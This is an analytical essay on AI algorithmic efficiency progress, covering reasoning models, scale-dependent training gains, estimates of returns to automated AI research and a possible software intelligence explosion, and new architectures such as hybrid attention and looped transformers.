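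Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration even though it is dated to April 2024, five months before o1. If they brought a sudden jump followed by faster growth, fitting two connected lines to the data would place the change in slope before the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found this pattern when it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Still, reasoning is unlikely to explain everything, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had already helped raise the record from 127 to 132 by May 2024.

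Progress accelerated on three of the four measures in the later study, all of which depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works best. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration.

### Efficiency estimates that leave out RL

Estimates based on pretraining loss, such as the threefold yearly gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, leave out RL, although two models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability. Estimates based on benchmarks include RL, but they also count improvements from longer answers as gains from training.

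In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher saw no reason to exclude reasoning training, comparing it to the transformer, another new method that later models were more likely to use. Including it seems right for the part of the gain that comes from training. Scher also conceded that comparisons may be unfair when one model uses far more compute per answer.

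A single tenfold gain within a two-year period multiplies the average yearly rate by 3.2, which would turn threefold yearly progress into more than ninefold. This could account for most of the gap between the threefold estimate for pretraining and Anson Ho's tenfold guess for all stages. If so, part of the higher rate came from a one-time gain, and forecasters should not assume the full rate will continue.

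Counting only pretraining compute also makes a model look more efficient than it is, by a factor of two if RL used as much compute as pretraining. Outsiders can rarely correct for this. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Moonshot's K2, Epoch AI could estimate only that the extra training probably used between 1% and 100% as much compute as the original model. Even total training compute can be misleading on its own. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137, but GPT-5 used less training compute because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model.

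## Whether gains depend on scale, and what follows for AI-run research

Most estimates of efficiency assume that a better training method saves the same share of compute at every model size. If the share instead grows with the size of the training run, some of the gains credited to better methods come from larger runs, and those gains would stop when runs stopped growing. This matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own training methods much faster than anyone can build new chips.

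### Small gains in small models

The central estimate of Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual changes behind it. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
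| Normalizing values before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of the original position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of a simpler feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the original normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The improvements also overlap. Undoing the newer position encoding, normalization, feed-forward network and learning-rate schedule together made the model only 1.33 times less efficient, although multiplying their separate effects predicted 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine. The test would then exaggerate what the modern engine contributes. The step from the LSTM to the modern transformer shows the same overlap, with a combined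 gain of 7.9-fold at this scale instead of the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers are hard to test in such small models. Published estimates of their gains are about 2x, 3x and 1.6x, respectively. Multiplying these by 7.9x gives 76x. That is probably too high, given how much gains overlap, but it still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

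### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, the team trained models of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. Undoing the four newer components barely changed the transformer's exponent, which fell from 0.093 to 0.089. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so the transformer's advantage over it grew with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the tested range. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

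The Chinchilla correction also becomes more valuable with scale, because the 2020 advice on splitting a compute budget was nearly right for small budgets but moves further from the optimum as budgets grow. Assuming that the Chinchilla formula is true, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a developer who follows the older advice uses 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴.

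They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split of the budget | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

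The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

The figure of 3.7 relies on the original Chinchilla constants. The same calculation gives about 2.4 with the constants re-estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues. The total would not change, because the team got 352 by dividing the transformer's full advantage, about 1,300, by the value of the correction.

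A 3,360-fold gain amounts to 2.1-fold a year. It is 6.5 times smaller than a 22,000-fold gain, and better training text, which the reconstruction leaves out, could explain most of the difference. Patel and Han measured a 1.51-fold yearly gain from better data in small models, and four years at that rate would multiply the total by 5.2.

Developers with small compute budgets gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over ten years.

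### Progress relative to what?

Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same recipe but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues assume that such a model is twice as efficient as a dense transformer at every scale. The developer's efficiency multiplier therefore stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers, but grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs.

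We therefore can't use a fast rate of progress measured against an old recipe to predict how much next year's recipe will improve on this year's. A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency needs an efficiency growth rate measured against a recent recipe. Otherwise, the calculation counts some of the growth in compute twice.

The 0% figure depends on mixture-of-experts having a constant multiplier, which is doubtful. Tian and colleagues found a multiplier of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP, and it grew with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an estimate of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. If these estimates are right, more of the historical gain depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

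Some gains shrink with scale instead. Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from 1.3-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew, and strict data filters that helped small models eventually held larger ones back.

### A long extrapolation from small models

The transformer's steeper curve is well established within the tested range, because the fitted laws follow the data closely there. The figure of 3,360 is much less certain because it depends on extrapolation. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 65,000. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated much further, to the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at which an LSTM would match the 2023 transformer, and no one is likely to train an LSTM that large to check.

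Small errors in slope lead to large errors in the estimated gain when extrapolated this far. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gain throughout this range.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer and lacked later improvements such as those in xLSTM. A two-layer version did worse and had an even shallower curve. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Porian and colleagues showed that poor settings can distort a transformer's scaling law, and the same could be true of the LSTM's. On the other hand, the models read only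 128 tokens at a time, which probably helped the LSTM, because LSTMs are worse than transformers at using distant words.

The agreement with Ho and colleagues is weak support because the uncertainty in their yearly rate compounds to several powers of ten over a decade. The reconstruction has also changed since the first version of the paper. According to Forethought, that version estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual growth of compute (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months).

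Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion earlier by a different method. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, describes the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI. The team surveyed successive generations of GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models and tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to improvements that need large amounts of compute.

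The 3.5 isn't directly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' figures, since FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations. The two teams also use different definitions. Sanderson and colleagues class an improvement as dependent on compute if it does little or nothing in small models. The transformer hardly fits that definition, because its modern version beat the LSTM 7.9-fold even in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison. An improvement can be easy to notice in a small experiment and still produce a much larger gain in a large run.

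### The feedback argument

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. If they learn to run equally capable AI with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems, which then look for the next improvement. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more research than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns. The result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without new chips.

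Economists summarize the balance in one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. From past data, they estimate it as:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also makes twice as many AI researchers available, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The doublings all take the same time if r is 1, get shorter if r is above 1, and get longer if it is below 1.

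The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that only the number of AI researchers limits the work. Its values of r are published central estimates, except for r = 1.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten, a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 22 months | 10 years |
| 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 4 months | 4 years |
| 1.26 | 7 weeks | 3 years |
| 1.89 | 10 days | 1.7 years |

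For years, progress looks much the same whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1, the value people often treat as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. With r at 1.07, progress is only slightly faster than steady exponential growth, but with r near 2 it would be much faster.

The last row also shows a problem with the simple model, which has AI researchers find an improvement and put it to use within ten days. That is probably less time than it takes to train a frontier model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies this delay, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the delay rapidly approaches zero. Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and thinks that models inspired by economics make the most explosive outcome look easier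 to reach than it is.

### Estimating r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most thorough recent estimate. The relevant efficiency is how much compute an AI researcher needs to run, not how much was used to train it. The paper pools one estimate based on the price of answers with three based on training, and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier central estimates of this ratio range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

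Tadepalli's model requires both high efficiency returns and rapid growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do. Without that growth, the tasks that still need people would eventually limit progress, because adding more AI researchers can't make up for a skill that none of them has. Tadepalli estimates the share's growth from how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown, and finds returns of 3.45, well above the required value of 1.

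An explosion needs both conditions, and both held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

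Dependence on scale affects the estimate of that rate. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools uses only the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, or 0.09 a year in logarithmic terms. On its own, this estimate would give an r of 0.1 and rule out an explosion. But it leaves out the transformer entirely, including its advantage in small models.

A fairer comparison holds compute fixed and counts every improvement. At the same growth in staff, the 7-month doubling time from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper would imply an r of about 1.4, and the 13-month doubling time at fixed compute would imply about 0.7. These numbers are rough because the growth in staff comes from a later period than much of the growth in efficiency. Estimates of r from the same history can fall above or below 1, depending on whether they include the extra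 gains from old discoveries as compute budgets grew.

### Davidson's correction

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this help inflates r, but argues that the effect is small for the way AI companies probably measure their own progress. The argument uses invented numbers:

1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
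2. In 2026, it trains a better model with a new recipe and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the company reports a gain of about threefold.
3. During an intelligence explosion, the company couldn't have tripled its compute. The relevant test is therefore to train the 2026 recipe with the 10²⁵ FLOP of 2025.
4. The 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model. The corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

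The bias is small because compute only tripled between the two measurements. Compute grew about a million-fold over the period that Ho and colleagues studied, so an old discovery such as the transformer had far more time to gain value.

The invented numbers are reasonable. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, tripling the transformer's compute raises its advantage over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.5. If a whole year's improvements depended on scale that strongly, the company's gain would fall from 3.3-fold (before rounding) to 2.2-fold, rather than to 2.5-fold.

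Davidson's conclusion that the drag is probably insignificant holds only if r starts comfortably above 1. A fall from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the logarithmic growth rate, and therefore r, by 24%. That would reduce an r of 1.89 to 1.4, which still allows an explosion, but it would reduce Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for one.

Writers for Epoch AI are more doubtful about an explosion. Josephson argues that computing power and better methods complement each other, because large compute budgets make the most important improvements possible. On this view, freezing compute would slow discovery and make each discovery less valuable.

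Forethought points out that dependence on scale could also support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes a new set of improvements possible, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find at today's scale or a larger one. They might find much less than past progress suggests, or much more. This is a fair reason to be less confident in any value of r, but not to expect a high one.

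### Can small experiments find the improvements?

Davidson's calculation assumes that the company has already found a new recipe. AI researchers would also have to find recipes by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Even a million AI researchers could be held up if they had to share one cluster.

How much this matters depends on how well labor can replace compute. Suppose research depends equally on labor and experiments. If the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labor can only double the output from a fixed amount of experimental compute. Above an elasticity of 1, output has no such ceiling, because better planning and analysis can make up for fewer experiments.

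Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity. Tadepalli reports that their estimates range from strict complements, where extra labor achieves nothing without extra compute, to substitutes. The answer depends mainly on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments, however clever the researchers are. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its 49% does not account for this limit.

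Some past improvements helped only large models, while others also helped small ones. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, did little for the small models researchers tested in 2019 and became useful only in larger ones. Magic likewise found that many improvements to tiny models did not carry over. But the transformer's advantage was obvious in small models. And although the mistake that Chinchilla corrected mattered most in large runs, Porian and colleagues later found the right split of compute between model size and training data using models with fewer than a billion parameters.

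Barnett (2025) examined the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute used roughly doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible even under a strict limit, such as the compute used to train GPT-2. This suggests that a shortage of compute would slow discovery without stopping it. But a count of innovations doesn't show whether the half possible under such a limit includes the most valuable ones.

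Davidson had made a related objection to Josephson's position, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab can now use hundreds of modern chips. That is tiny compared with a full training run, but it is far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal improvements that depend on scale. If so, a lab that stopped buying chips today could still find many of these improvements.

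Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more experiments are the best way to settle such disagreements. One test would be to give capable researchers, human or AI, different amounts of compute and see how much having less compute limits their progress.

The dispute also affects policy. Some proposals would limit the size of training runs, for example to 10²⁴ FLOP, and also restrict research. They assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If much of that progress depends on larger runs, Forethought argues, a limit on compute would stay effective for longer and restrictions on research would be less necessary. Slowing research while allowing compute to grow would be harder, because scale makes good ideas easier to spot. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is now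 so large that even a badly built transformer would stand out.

### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research on models in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. To make the estimate, Anthropic divided the research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed about 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models.

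These shares do not directly measure how much AI speeds up progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure of research progress. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that a large rise in code overstates the rise in progress. When code is easier to produce, researchers use it to test more ideas, including weaker ones they would once have skipped. If half the time spent on a project goes to work other than coding that can't be sped up, instant coding would only double the project's speed. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

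METR also tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

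The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and other analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or threefold. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario some of them published in 2025. They now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

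Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI research as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

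A doubling in the speed of progress does not show that r is above 1. AECI measures capability, so it rises with larger training runs as well as with better recipes. Progress can also speed up while AI takes over more of the research, then slow down again if later improvements are too hard to find. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of the basis for this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson proposes training this year's recipe with last year's compute, which would test r more directly. The labs could publish the resulting multiplier without describing the recipe.

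## Architectures that might change the scaling law, 2020 to 2026

Most improvements to a training recipe save about the same share of compute at every scale, but a design with a higher scaling exponent would save a larger share as scale increases. At an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute, while at 0.20 it takes 32 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent. Whether another design could raise it again depends partly on what determines the exponent, which theorists disagree about.

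### Where the exponent comes from

One group of theories attributes the exponent to the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph has millions of pixel values, but many fewer quantities, such as the angle of a face and the direction of the light, might account for most of the differences between photographs. If there are d such quantities, the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold.

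A network in effect divides this surface into regions and makes a simple prediction in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and therefore about 2^d times as many parameters, so loss falls slowly when d is large. The theory predicts an exponent of about 4/d for model size. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models would imply about 53 dimensions.

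Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to dataset size and tested it on images. Switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed the exponent considerably, while merging the labels into broader categories did not. That supports the theory, since only the first two changes alter the surface on which the inputs lie. The predicted link between the surface's dimension and the exponent was clear in artificial tasks where the team set the dimension, but much less clear on standard image datasets.

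Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the exponent from the frequencies of separate skills and facts, much as "Effective Frontiers" later did with patterns in text:

1. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and let the frequency of skill k be proportional to k^(−(α+1)).
2. A network learns the most common skills first. Once it has learned n of them, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest, which is roughly n^(−α).
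3. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and loss falls as N^(−α).
4. If every skill takes a minimum number of examples, D examples are enough for about D^(1/(α+1)) skills, and loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks that behaves this way. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, yet the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real text is more tentative. On most tokens, loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which the team explains by supposing that most predictions draw on many skills.

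The formulas also fit Chinchilla poorly. With the re-estimated exponent for model size, 0.348, step 4 predicts an exponent of 0.26 for data, but the measured value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a variant in which the exponents for model size and training time are equal, which agrees better with published results. Both versions still fail in the simple case where the skill ranked k is 1/k as common as the first, because they predict no improvement with scale.

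Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from features that nearly all current models share, and that data and architecture change only the height of the curve. They identify three sources of error:

- Softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, approaches a sharply peaked answer more and more slowly. This makes the error fall as the cube root of training time.
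- A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. This error is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- Layers do similar work and average out each other's mistakes, which leaves an error inversely proportional to depth.

The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the second and third errors fall as N^(−1/3). The first falls as D^(−1/3), because training time is proportional to the amount of text, D. With N and D both growing as the square root of compute, loss falls as C^(−1/6), an exponent of 0.167. This is between the Chinchilla estimates of 0.154 and 0.178. Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis. Other teams have measured exponents from about 0.1 to 0.25, although some of that spread comes from different assumptions about the irreducible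 loss.

If any of these theories were exactly right, ordinary changes to the architecture could not make the curve steeper. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites results that count against such a strong conclusion. Building the right physical symmetries into networks that predict the forces between atoms changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. In another study, letting networks learn their own features improved the exponents when their initial features suited the task poorly, but helped little when those features suited it well.

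### Ten designs and their slopes

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs by training more than 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. The slopes of the scaling curves differed widely. The plain transformer had the best slope, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs much less compute on long texts. Tripling the compute per step lowered the transformer's loss by 8.4% and Performer's by only 2.7%. A convolutional design, which combines each token with its neighbors, hardly improved between 741 million and 2.3 billion parameters. ALBERT, which uses one set of parameters for all its layers, got worse as it grew.

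One explanation, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), is that an assumption built into a network helps when the network is too small to learn the structure of the data for itself. But no such assumption matches real data perfectly, so with enough compute it becomes a handicap. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general version of this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

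The ranking of the ten designs is less reliable than the finding that they differ. Tay and colleagues trained every model, whatever its size, for the same number of steps and with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues later showed how much such choices can distort a slope. The experiment does establish that it is easy to find a design that scales worse than the transformer.

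### A fixed-size memory

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models and linear attention instead keep a summary of fixed size, called the state, and update it after each token. LSTMs did this too, but they had to process tokens in order. The newer designs restrict the updates to operations that a chip can group and calculate in parallel, much as several people can add up parts of a long list and then combine their totals.

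Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, made state-space models competitive with transformers. Its largest version, with 2.8 billion parameters, performed about as well as transformers twice its size. But Mamba's fixed-size state can't hold everything in a text that keeps growing, as Millidge explains in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). Developers therefore mix state-space layers with transformer layers.

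Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025) has three linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention. The company trained a test model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In its scaling experiments, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much training compute as the hybrid. The savings were larger in use, where the model needed up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

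*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public comparison of two hybrids, found similar results. It trained models with the designs of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Ai2's OLMo 3, using the same data and tokenizer for both. In Qwen3.5, three quarters of the layers use linear attention. In OLMo 3, the same share use attention limited to nearby tokens. The remaining layers in both use full attention. The table shows the largest runs in which each model was close to the best size for its compute budget.

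| Design | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.629 |
| OLMo 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.613 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.542 |
| OLMo 3 | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.489 |

Based on interpolation between these points, the OLMo 3 design needs about 1.3 times as much compute to reach a loss of either 2.613 or 2.542. This looks like a shift of the curve, but the range is far too narrow to rule out a small change in slope.

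Reducing attention's compute can't save much on short texts, where attention uses only a small share of the total, but the savings grow with the length of the text. Sparse attention is another way to get these savings, in which the model keeps every earlier token but attends to only some of them. Currently, a smaller attention module selects those tokens. This module still processes every earlier token, so compute still grows with the square of the text's length, but with a smaller constant factor.

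### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers more than once. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters, which might help with problems that take many steps. A 12-layer model that runs all its layers twice stores half as many parameters as a 24-layer model but does about the same number of operations. Many favorable results for looped models come from comparisons with ordinary models that had the same number of parameters but used much less compute.

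*SMELT* (2026), by a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compared looped and non-looped models with nearly equal operations per token, total parameters, and memory for earlier tokens. The team used mixture-of-experts models, which make such matching possible. In one pair, the looped model ran the middle 6 of its 12 layers twice. To offset the extra operations, the team narrowed the network from 1,280 to 1,056 values per token, then restored the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288.

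Looping the middle half of the layers worked better than looping all of them, and two passes worked better than three or four. The largest models had 54 billion parameters, of which about 1.6 billion were active. Looping saved 7% to 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, depending on how sparse the model was, and 15% to 18% at 10²¹ FLOP. The fitted exponent rose from 0.237 to 0.250.

I would not put much weight on that difference in slope. The team fitted the irreducible loss separately for each design, and it came out 0.005 nats higher for the looped one. Assuming a higher irreducible loss makes the rest of the curve look steeper. If the two fitted laws held indefinitely, the ordinary model would eventually reach a lower loss, because its irreducible loss is lower. The team attributes the difference in irreducible loss to noise in the fits, but some of the difference in slope may then be noise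 too. At 10²² FLOP, beyond the measured range, the 95% interval for the saving in the sparsest models runs from zero to about half.

Other results are mixed. *SMELT* describes a study of dense models in which running a block r times was worth only r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes therefore helped only as much as 1.9 separate blocks but used as much compute as four, so looping was less efficient than adding blocks. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* that the benefit of looping approaches a ceiling. Their law, fitted on models with up to eight passes, predicted the loss at 16 passes with about a third of the error of a law without a ceiling. More experts raised the ceiling, probably because the model can route a token to different experts on each pass.

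The same Meta team also trained models on trillions of tokens. A looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests, using the same training compute. The looped model saved memory but not training compute, and it needed more compute to answer.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) made more passes useful in *Looping Beyond Twice* by giving each pass its own router, so that tokens would not keep returning to the same experts. Their 700-million-parameter model did best with five passes. Perplexity fell from 18.36 to 16.54 at nearly equal compute, a drop in loss of 0.10 nats, several times the gains in *SMELT*. Average accuracy on benchmarks rose only from 38.84% to 39.53%. A perplexity gain this large should be tested at several model sizes.

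### Adding depth during training

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent evidence for a steeper curve. The researchers, at New York University and the company Q Labs, made two changes to an ordinary transformer.

One addresses a weakness of deep networks. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total grows from layer to layer, so the later layers' contributions become relatively small and barely change the prediction. The team's "boundary operator" rescales the total at certain points and adds back the output of the first few layers. It uses almost no compute.

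The other change is to start with a shallower network and make it deeper partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so much of a deep network may be wasted early on. Half to four fifths of the way through training, the team copies the middle layers, inserts the copies, and trains the originals and copies with separate weights.

They trained models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and calculated compute multipliers over the ordinary transformer.

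| Design | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer, no other change | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, middle layers doubled from the start | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, with middle layers doubled again during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The multiplier in the first row is the same at any amount of compute, while the others grow with compute. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with the architecture in the last row, using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run on that data included in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted, and its multiplier was about 1.8. Extrapolating the fitted laws to 10²⁵ FLOP gives a multiplier of 2.7.

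The 7.4-billion-parameter model also used about 20 times less compute than a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 to match its estimated benchmark score. Most of that gap comes from factors other than the new design, such as better training text. On the same benchmarks, the new design needed 2.5 to 3.5 times less compute than the team's own ordinary transformer.

Even if the change in slope is real, it is small. The multiplier grows by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute, equivalent to an exponent 4% to 5% higher. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with the same increase. The models tested were dense. Outside tests at larger scale are needed to show whether the gain survives in a mixture-of-experts model and whether it adds to the gains from other remedies for the same weakness, such as the attention residuals in Kimi K3.

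Reusing the same parameters on every pass did not steepen the curve in these experiments, which conflicts with *SMELT*'s interpretation of its result. It did help when text was scarce, probably because extra passes add depth without adding parameters that the model could use to memorize the text. With 100 million tokens repeated ten times, the best number of passes rose from about one to about seven as compute grew. Looping matched the lowest loss of ordinary models, whose weight decay was tuned for each size, using 2.2 times less compute.

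### Energy-based models and learning after training

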